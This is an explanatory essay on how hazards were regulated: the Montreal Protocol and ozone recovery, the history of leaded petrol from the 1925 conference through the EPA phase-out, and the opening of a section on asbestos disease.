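
No commercial substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration existed in 1981, and companies had little reason to develop them until they expected regulation. This complicates the common view that the ozone layer was an easy case because substitutes existed. Growth in other uses offset the reductions from spray cans, and world production of CFCs began to rise again in the early 1980s.

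### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on any chemical. The British team published its Antarctic measurements two months later, so the discovery of the ozone hole can't be why the talks began.

The hole did add urgency to the next round of negotiations, but its cause was still in dispute, and the negotiators deliberately based their case on the global theory. While diplomats finished the text in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments into the hole from southern Chile. The flights produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, but the scientists released their results about two weeks after the treaty was signed on 16 September 1987. Governments had agreed to binding limits before anyone had proved what caused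 the most alarming damage.

The Montreal Protocol required richer countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also froze consumption of halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers and destroy ozone even more efficiently than CFCs. The response lag is 13 years if it ends when the treaty was signed in 1987, or 15 if it ends when the treaty took effect in 1989.

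CFCs last so long that the amount in the atmosphere would have grown even if emissions had been halved. Under the treaty's original terms, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into the twenty-first century, and the treaty worked because its members later tightened those terms.

| Year and place | Main change for richer countries |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Cut CFCs by half by the end of the 1990s and freeze halons |
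| 1990, London | End CFCs and halons by 2000; add carbon tetrachloride and another solvent |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; add HCFCs |
| 2007, Montreal | Speed up the end of HCFCs, mainly in poorer countries |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut HFCs, which warm the climate, by about 85% by 2036 |

Companies temporarily replaced CFCs with HCFCs, close relatives that do less damage to ozone because most of them break down lower in the atmosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The same treaty now covers both generations of substitutes. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), countries are still phasing out HCFCs while they reduce HFCs.

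### How the treaty could tighten

Most treaties change slowly because every amendment needs ratification. The Montreal Protocol requires ratification only for adding a new chemical. At their regular meetings, members can bring forward the phase-out deadline for a chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The change binds every member after six months, including any that voted against it. Members have always agreed by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one country to hold out.

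Three expert panels provide the reasons for changing the treaty. One assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third the available technology and its cost. They must report at least every four years. The technology panel is unusual because it includes engineers from companies that use the chemicals. These engineers know which substitutes work, but they may also have an interest in saying that none do. Including them seems to have helped on balance, since the panel kept finding that industry could move faster than the existing deadlines required. The panel could not help where no substitute existed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft still carry a halon to put out fires because there is no effective alternative.

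Trade rules made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The rules also extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to profit by attracting CFC factories from its neighbours would have found few customers. As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank, which gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

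Poorer countries had a fair objection, since they had caused little of the damage and were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until the London meeting of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the additional cost of switching. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. That includes $360 million in new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

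These rules work only if violations can be detected. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. But monitoring stations are sparse, and at the November 2026 meeting members could not agree on how to run new ones in regions that lack them, or on measures against illegal trade.

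### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986 the American industry lobby, with DuPont's support, accepted that an international limit on the growth of CFCs would be reasonable. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, but it still opposed a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

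DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to new scientific findings. On 15 March of that year, an international panel organized by NASA had reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969, and that chlorine was largely responsible for the Antarctic hole. These findings met the condition DuPont set in its 1975 advertisements, and they fit the timing of its decision well. They do not explain the 1986 shift, when scientists did not yet know what caused the hole and the latest official forecast of global ozone loss was low.

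Expected regulation better explains DuPont's position in 1986. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA for failing to act, and the settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate. American producers had already lost their domestic spray-can market, while European producers had kept theirs. If limits were coming anyway, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also bound its competitors than with another law that applied only in the United States.

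A more cynical reading is that DuPont expected to profit, as James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make, and they brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell at higher prices, and a company with a strong research department could expect a larger share of the market. European officials suspected at the time that the Americans had replacements ready and were using concern about the ozone layer to sell them.

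Edward Parson disputes the stronger version of this in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), because no company had a commercial substitute for the main uses in 1986. DuPont had cut back its research years before, which would be odd for a firm planning to beat its competitors to a substitute. The profit motive seems to better explain why DuPont did not fight regulation to the end. Once a ban seemed likely, the company could make money by moving first, and it invested heavily in substitutes. But regulation made the substitutes profitable, so profit alone cannot explain why regulation came.

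### Costs, benefits and carbon dioxide

The United States had a strong selfish reason to act. The EPA estimated that the 1987 treaty would cost the country $21 billion up to 2165, in 1985 dollars, and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, its benefits would have fallen to $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the cost.

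The benefit estimates are uncertain because they depend on the value a government places on a life, and on ozone chemistry and human habits more than a century ahead. But they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to reverse the conclusion. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found in 1987 that the benefits far exceeded the costs. This helped the treaty's supporters in an administration whose interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

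The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares these figures with those for carbon dioxide in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required richer countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. One prominent estimate, by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, put the costs to the United States at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Sunstein argues that American leaders were about equally self-interested in both cases, and that the difference in costs and benefits largely explains why the country led on ozone but refused to ratify Kyoto.

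The $12 billion is an estimate of what Kyoto would have achieved, not of the total damage from climate change, and Kyoto was a weak treaty that put no limits on emissions from China or India. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage considerably. But Sunstein's explanation concerns what American officials believed at the time, so later estimates do not refute it.

The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the design of the treaties. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that the Montreal Protocol made it in each country's interest to join, whatever its government thought of the ozone layer, because the fund rewarded countries for joining and the trade rules punished them for staying out. Kyoto had no comparable penalty, and one would have been hard to write. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but nearly every traded product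 took energy to make, and working out how much carbon dioxide each one caused is much harder.

The two accounts are compatible, since Sunstein explains why the United States was willing to move first and Barrett explains why other countries joined the treaty and stayed in it. Both accounts depend on CFCs being a minor product that a modern economy could replace without changing much else, which was not true of coal and oil in 1997.

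The ozone treaty also limited climate change by accident, because CFCs are potent greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol would be preventing annual emissions five to six times as large as the cuts required by the Kyoto Protocol's first target. The 2016 agreement on HFCs should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

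### The world avoided

Newman and colleagues simulated a world that went on making CFCs until 2065. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated how much the treaty had already achieved, using a simulation in which chlorine kept rising but the weather matched what actually occurred. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. Ozone over the northern mid-latitudes would have fallen by about 15%, more than twice the actual decline, and a deep hole would have formed over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2011. These results are easier to trust than Newman's because they cover only a couple of decades and don't depend on guesses about future weather.

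Estimating how much illness ozone loss would cause takes more assumptions. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide. That figure depends on how much time people spend in the sun, which they might have changed as the danger grew. It also leaves out later cases, because skin cancer often develops decades after exposure.

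In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues estimated another harm from uncontrolled CFCs. Strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, which would then take less carbon dioxide out of the air. In their model, a world with uncontrolled CFCs was about 2.5°C warmer by the end of the century than it would otherwise have been, with about 1.7°C from the gases' own greenhouse effect and 0.8°C from damage to plants. The estimate for plants is less certain because experiments have not exposed whole forests to radiation that strong.

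In all the models, substantial damage would have occurred by now without the treaty, and the results for the years up to 2013 involve very little speculation. The harm therefore counts as prevented.

### The state of the ozone layer in 2026

Countries have ended 99.5% of their use of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count, but the atmosphere responds much more slowly. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, WMO reported in 2025. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic, and much later over the Antarctic. The treaty's scientists have since published the executive summary of the next assessment, and the main report is due at the end of 2026. According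 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the new assessment also covers a possible new hazard from proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere.

The large hole of 2026 peaked on 18 September at 10.5 million square miles, about 90% of the record set in 2000. NOAA attributes its size to the weather. Large waves of air normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex. In August and September these waves were unusually weak, so the strongest winds stayed further from the pole and enclosed a larger area of cold air in which the clouds could form. Although the hole was wide, ozone concentrations stayed above those of the most depleted years of the early 2000s, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

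The ozone hole was much weaker in 2025. Its greatest shortfall of ozone was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the WMO bulletin.

A more serious concern is that the Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as *feedstocks*, or raw materials for making other chemicals. One of these is carbon tetrachloride, the solvent that did the earliest damage. Factories consume nearly all of the feedstock, so negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape, and they expected this use to decline. Instead it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to research in Nature Communications that Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes. Emissions are therefore about nineteen times what the assumed leak rate would have given at the 2000 level of use.

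If feedstock emissions continue at current rates, the researchers expect them to delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, until about 2073. The assessment gives 2040 for most of the world, so the two dates evidently rest on different measures of recovery, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date. IISD reported that members of the treaty discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision. They have the means to act, since the treaty already lists the chemicals and the leaks come from a limited number of factories.

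Half a century after Stolarski and Cicerone studied the Shuttle, researchers are again examining how rockets affect the ozone layer. In *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025) modelled the effect of 2,040 launches in 2030, about eight times as many as in 2024. Ozone outside the polar regions fell by 0.29% in the model. The ozone layer has been recovering by about 0.3% per decade, so launches at that rate would cancel roughly ten years of recovery. With 884 launches, the loss was 0.17%, too small to distinguish from chance.

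An earlier study by Ryan and colleagues, which assumed much slower growth in launches, found a loss of only 0.01%. Most of the disagreement is about how fast the space industry will grow. Revell's team also left out the nitrogen oxides that form when satellites burn up on reentry. Vliex and colleagues analyzed the launches of 2022 and attributed a significant part of the ozone loss to those gases, according to Eos' *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth's Ozone Layer*.

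Much of the ozone loss in Revell's model came from chlorine in the exhaust of solid-fuel boosters, and most of the rest came from soot. Liquid fuels release no chlorine, so a substitute already exists for that part of the problem. However, the Montreal Protocol restricts the production and trade of listed chemicals and does not limit rocket emissions.

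## Leaded petrol, with the burden of proof on those who warned

American officials waited for proof that leaded petrol was harmful, whereas governments agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had proved what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. Scientists warned in the 1920s that exhaust from leaded petrol would slowly poison people. The companies that sold the fuel replied that it should stay on sale until somebody demonstrated the harm, and for about forty years they also funded most of the research into whether it was harmful.

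### Why the companies chose lead

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it, and squeezing it harder gets more work out of the same fuel. With the petrol of the 1920s, high compression also caused *knock*, in which part of the mixture burned in a sudden burst that rattled the engine and could damage it. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors (GM), told a government conference that cars turned only about 5% of the energy in their petrol into work, and that engines with higher compression could be at least 50% more efficient (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

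Kettering's researchers, led by Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, found that iodine stopped knock, and then that aniline did. In December 1921 they found that *tetraethyl lead*, a liquid compound of lead that dissolves in petrol, also worked. One part in 1,300 was enough. In the hot cylinder it breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical chain reactions behind knock. The lead oxide fouled the spark plugs, so the team added a bromine compound that turned it into lead bromide, which left with the exhaust and carried the lead into the street.

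According to *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, had the same effect on knock as tetraethyl lead when it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel. Two dozen other countries routinely used alcohol blends by 1925. Midgley had acknowledged in a 1922 paper that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, yet in April 1925 he told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". Kettering was more careful at the conference, granting that alcohols allowed high compression without knock, but he did not discuss blending them into ordinary petrol.

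Lead was cheap and potentially very profitable. A penny's worth treated a gallon, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Nobody could patent ethanol, and an oil company that mixed it into petrol would sell less oil. Kovarik shows convincingly that the companies knew of alternatives, but not that these would have cost drivers as little. Treating a gallon took well over a hundred times as much ethanol as lead additive.

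In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to sell the additive, and the chemical firm DuPont, a part-owner of GM, made most of it. They called both the company and the product "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead.

### The warnings and the first deaths

In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that it might be "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust from exhausts would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The service's head of chemistry advised against investigating, because the work might take a year and ordinary use would show whether there was a risk (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental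 data.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By 1924 the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publishing them.

In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of 49 workers, five died and 35 others fell seriously ill. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant where workers snatched at imaginary insects so often that they called it "the House of the Butterflies". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of journalists to show that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

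The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger from lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American expert on workplace lead poisoning, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where dust could not collect.

Bayway was a trigger event, but it drew urgent attention to the less important danger. The dead men had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, which passes through the skin and attacks the brain. The greater danger was that the public would breathe and swallow much smaller amounts of lead dust for years. The companies could answer the outcry by enclosing machinery and disciplining workers, and then argue that they had solved the problem.

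In a speech on 21 April 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied car exhaust, predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought both sides together in Washington on 20 May. He reminded them that no federal law let the Public Health Service restrict the fuel, even if it turned out to be dangerous.

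Henderson estimated that someone who spent ten hours a day on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead daily. In that time the person would breathe 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air, of which about one part in 10,000 was carbon monoxide. Henderson calculated from the chemistry of exhaust that each litre of carbon monoxide would come with a little over a milligram of lead. By one published estimate, a milligram every day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning.

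Hamilton stressed that lead builds up slowly in the body and rarely causes striking symptoms. She said a careful employer might control lead in a factory, then asked, "But how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find something else, and cited a precedent from the First World War, when a solvent in the varnish on British fighter planes had poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. Britain found a substitute in 1917, when it badly needed planes.

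The companies' main medical witness was Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist from Cincinnati whose job at the Dayton plant was to study the hazards and keep the workers from falling ill. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. When he killed some of each, he found about as much lead in the untreated animals as in the treated. Someone had stored old cans of the additive in the same room, and the dust had spread. Kehoe said this contamination had no bearing on the diluted fuel, but Henderson thought it showed what would happen wherever people kept such a substance.

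Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard", but said that something so useful should not be thrown away "on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof of harm should stop its development. *Kehoe's rule* was that lead would stay on sale until somebody showed that it did harm. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces the lead industry's decades of self-regulation to this principle.

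Henderson wanted the opposite rule. He wrote in a private letter that such a substance should stay out of general use "until it is proved harmless". Taken literally, that is too strict, because nobody can prove a substance harmless at every dose. Hamilton's request was more practical, because she asked for a search for other additives rather than a proof. If another additive could do the same job, the evidence against lead did not have to be complete.

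Ethyl had already suspended sales on 5 May. Two health officials proposed that the conference call for distribution to stay suspended during an investigation. Howard replied that the company was inclined to agree but objected "most strenuously" to the conference making that call. The delegates settled for praising Ethyl's decision and asking Cumming to appoint seven experts, who would report by January if possible.

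### A study of 252 men

The experts had about seven months, and their investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, similar men who did not, and 61 workers from two factories with heavy lead dust. The design was good for its time, because each man had a random number and the doctors and laboratory staff did not know his group. They measured lead in the men's faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, an early sign that the body is absorbing lead.

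The Surgeon General's committee (1926) found no difference between drivers who used leaded petrol and drivers who did not. Garage workers differed slightly, with about 15% of those who handled leaded petrol having more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash in their faeces, compared with 6% of those who handled ordinary petrol. Nobody in either group had clear symptoms. The committee therefore found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that suitable regulations controlled it.

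The study could detect poisoning in grown men after about two years. It included no women or children, and could not detect illness that took decades to appear. The committee acknowledged much of this, and warned that wider use might create a greater hazard and that even slight storage of lead could eventually cause chronic disease. It wanted Congress to pay for further research and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but it did. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* contained only suggestions for the states to adopt, and Ethyl resumed sales in 1926. From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

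Neither side had estimated the exposure well. One committee member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, guessed that traffic would put about 0.02 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead into each cubic metre of air. Henderson's figure of half a milligram a day implies about 110 micrograms. When the Public Health Service studied three cities in the early 1960s, it found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms, assuming that Kovarik's account, which prints milligrams, meant micrograms. On that reading, Henderson's estimate was at least four times too high and Hunt's at least seventy times too low.

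### Why nobody could meet Kehoe's rule

Kehoe's rule works only if someone independent is looking for the harm, and after 1926 hardly anyone in the United States was. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director while he held a chair at the University of Cincinnati and ran an industry-funded laboratory there. A Public Health Service official later said it was "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group to do all the work on a subject. In 1943, when the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning, lead industry officials offered him research money and then threatened to sue him.

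Kehoe also counted only noticeable symptoms as harm, which left out most of the damage lead did. He gave volunteers measured amounts of lead and concluded that adults showed no such symptoms below 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. For children he set the limit at 60. Doctors used these levels to diagnose lead poisoning for decades. They would not have noticed that a child had lost a few IQ points, or counted that child as poisoned.

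Widespread exposure then made it hard to discover what lead did at common levels, because researchers had almost no children with lower levels for comparison. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, point out that before the phase-out virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Researchers also lacked the instruments to measure such small quantities widely until about 1970, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

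*Manufactured doubt* means keeping a scientific question open in public in order to delay action. A company can do this without lying, by funding research on safe questions, stressing whatever remains uncertain and attacking its critics' methods. Under Kehoe's rule, an open question is enough to keep the product on sale. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, was secretly a consultant to Ethyl when he wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* defending the fuel's safety. As late as 1995, Associated Octel, a British maker of the additive, described lead as "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar and salt", in a statement reproduced by the Oxford Lead Symposium.

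Cigarette makers used the same method. In 1954 they answered the evidence on lung cancer by founding a research committee and advertising it in hundreds of American newspapers. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Asbestos companies also kept some of their own findings secret.

Some of the doubt about lead was genuine. The 1926 committee consisted of respected scientists who interpreted their data reasonably. Even in the early 1970s, many public health officials with no stake in petrol thought the serious danger to children was old lead paint, and feared that a campaign against exhaust would take money away from dealing with it.

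### Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

Kehoe had found lead in people who did not work with it, and argued that this was natural. He said people had always taken in lead from food and water, and that their bodies got rid of it. Other scientists had disagreed at the 1925 conference, where Joseph Aub of Harvard said he found no lead in the stools of normal people in New England.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the question by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth from meteorites, in which uranium slowly decays into lead. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he developed far cleaner methods. Using them, he found that earlier scientists had mistaken this contamination for the natural background.

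In 1965 Patterson published a comparison of current lead levels with natural ones. According to Caltech, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. He concluded that they were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". The air in the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and members of Caltech's board who worked in the oil industry pressed the university to dismiss him. Polar ice cores later confirmed that lead levels had risen with industry.

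The comparison with untreated guinea pigs in 1925 was an early example of the same mistake. If all the subjects in a comparison have absorbed lead, a normal level is not evidence of a safe one. Patterson's measurements removed an important defence of leaded petrol, but they did not meet Kehoe's rule because they did not show that the lead was making anyone ill.

### Catalytic converters and a new legal test

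The first large cut in lead came partly from efforts to reduce other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and the gases that cause smog by 90%. GM preferred to do this with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe whose platinum surface turns harmful gases into safer ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol. From 1975, most new American cars ran on it.

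Older cars could still use leaded petrol, so the EPA also planned a health-based limit on its lead content. It gave the work to Kenneth Bridbord, a doctor just out of training, and David Hanson, who was in his first full-time job. By their own account, they got the task because nobody else was available and most colleagues expected them to fail. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Industry representatives told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient. They also warned that the rule might close 50 refineries, but it was followed by the closure of one small, old refinery.

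The EPA's first proposal, in 1972, relied on a formula that linked lead in the air to lead in the blood. Critics showed that the formula was weak, and the EPA dropped it. Bridbord and Hanson turned to newer evidence that children were swallowing lead in dirt and dust near busy roads. They decided not to rely on Patterson's work because it did not link particular amounts of lead in petrol to particular harms, and a successful court challenge to it might have overturned the whole rule. After an environmental group sued over the delay, a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. In December 1973 the EPA issued a rule meant to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980.

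Ethyl and other companies challenged the EPA's rule on leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the two sides disagreed about what those words required. In January 1975 a panel of three judges set the rule aside, but in March 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, by five votes to four. The majority held that "endanger" means something less than actual harm. The EPA could therefore act on a significant risk without waiting for people to be harmed, and the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. The agency still had to give a rational account of its evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. People now argue over much the same choice for AI, whether regulators may act on a significant risk or must wait for evidence of actual harm.

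The response lag is 54 years if measured from Clark's letter of 1922 to 1976, when the rule took effect, and the outcome is "neglected". Converters alone would have ended most use of lead, but slowly. In 1985, ten years after they became common, 40% of the petrol sold in America was still leaded.

### Needleman's teeth

The best-known evidence that low levels of lead harm children came after the court's decision. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, used milk teeth to measure past exposure because teeth store lead for years, while blood mostly shows recent exposure. He and his colleagues collected shed teeth from more than 2,000 pupils in the first two years of school in two towns near Boston. They then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had ever had symptoms of lead poisoning.

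The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. After adjustment for differences such as the mother's intelligence and the family's social class, the children with more lead still did worse, with an average IQ about four and a half points lower. Teachers rated the larger group without knowing the lead levels. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher described the child as distractible or disorganized.

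In the early 1980s a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Scientific advisers to the EPA eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991 Needleman faced a misconduct inquiry through the National Institutes of Health. Kovarik traces the inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl. Investigators found errors in Needleman's published account but no misconduct.

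The statistical criticism deserved an answer, because poor children tend both to live near traffic and to do worse at school, and no single study of 158 children could fully separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues did much better in 2005 by combining seven studies that had followed 1,333 children in several countries. As blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by about 6.9 points. More than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms, whereas Kehoe had considered a child with 60 free of symptoms.

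### The phase-out and what it achieved

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst, helped prevent this with calculations that supported much stricter limits. The EPA's 1985 analysis compared the costs and benefits of cutting lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. These are its estimates for 1986.

| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
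|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Less high blood pressure and heart disease in adults | 5,897 |
| Less car maintenance | 914 |
| Better health and less remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The estimated benefits of the new limit on lead in petrol were about thirteen times the cost. The largest benefit, from lower blood pressure, was also the least certain because the research was new. Without it, the benefits were still three times the cost. Lead compounds corroded exhausts and spoiled spark plugs, and the savings on maintenance alone exceeded the cost of refining, so the rule would have been worth having even without any health benefits. The EPA brought in the new limit in 1986, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

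American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the mid-1970s. By 1996 the national average was 3.6. The share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000, according to Bridbord and Hanson. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and new paint in those years, but cutting the lead in petrol was probably the main cause of the decline. Between 1976 and 1980 blood lead fell in step with the amount of lead in petrol, and other countries later saw the same pattern.

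Poorer countries took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's letter. The United Nations Environment Programme, which had campaigned for the change, said the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That number comes from a 2011 study by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, who had to extrapolate to many countries with few measurements.

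Estimates of deaths from lead vary widely. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 900,000 deaths to lead from all sources, while Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million from heart disease and strokes alone. Most of the gap arises because the lower estimate counts only the damage lead does by raising blood pressure, while the higher one includes other ways it may harm the heart.

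The loss of intelligence is somewhat better established. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or about 2.6 points each. The estimated average for people born in the late 1960s was nearly six. National surveys of blood lead began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier exposure from the amount of leaded petrol Americans had burned. The total could be well off, but there is no serious doubt that lead exposure lowers children's IQ.

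Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol, and they are now the largest source of lead in American air. They still use it because some of their engines need fuel with a very high resistance to knock, and an engine failure is far more dangerous in flight than on the road. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that these emissions endanger public health, which obliges the government to regulate them but doesn't itself ban the fuel. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration approved one of the unleaded substitutes for use in nearly all piston aircraft, but some owners and manufacturers worry that it damages paint and seals. A 2024 law requires most airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until a suitable replacement is available or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first.

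## Asbestos, with disease that came decades after exposure

When American refiners cut the lead in petrol, the lead in people's blood fell within a few years. Cutting asbestos dust takes a generation to reduce deaths, because the fibres cause disease decades after people breathe them. In the meantime, a government that does nothing looks no worse than one that acts. This delay explains much of the neglect that followed, but not the first thirty years of it, when workers in the dustiest rooms were already dying young.

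### How the fibres cause disease

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres and resist fire. Manufacturers mainly used chrysotile (white asbestos), amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in *Late lessons*, a fibre just large enough to see is a bundle of about two million finer ones. Cutting or rubbing the material releases the finer fibres, and the thinnest travel deep into the lungs. White blood cells normally swallow dust and carry it away, but a long fibre is too big for one cell to swallow. The cells keep attacking it and release chemicals that inflame and damage the surrounding tissue.

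*Asbestosis* is scarring of the lungs caused by long inflammation from asbestos fibers. The lungs stiffen and pass less oxygen to the blood, so the patient becomes breathless. The disease usually takes years of heavy exposure to develop. The same inflammation, along with damage to the DNA of nearby cells, can cause lung cancer. In one study of American workers, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by about five and smoking alone by about ten, but the two together multiplied it by more than fifty. *Mesothelioma* is a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs or abdomen, and it normally kills within a year. A few months of exposure can be enough to cause it.

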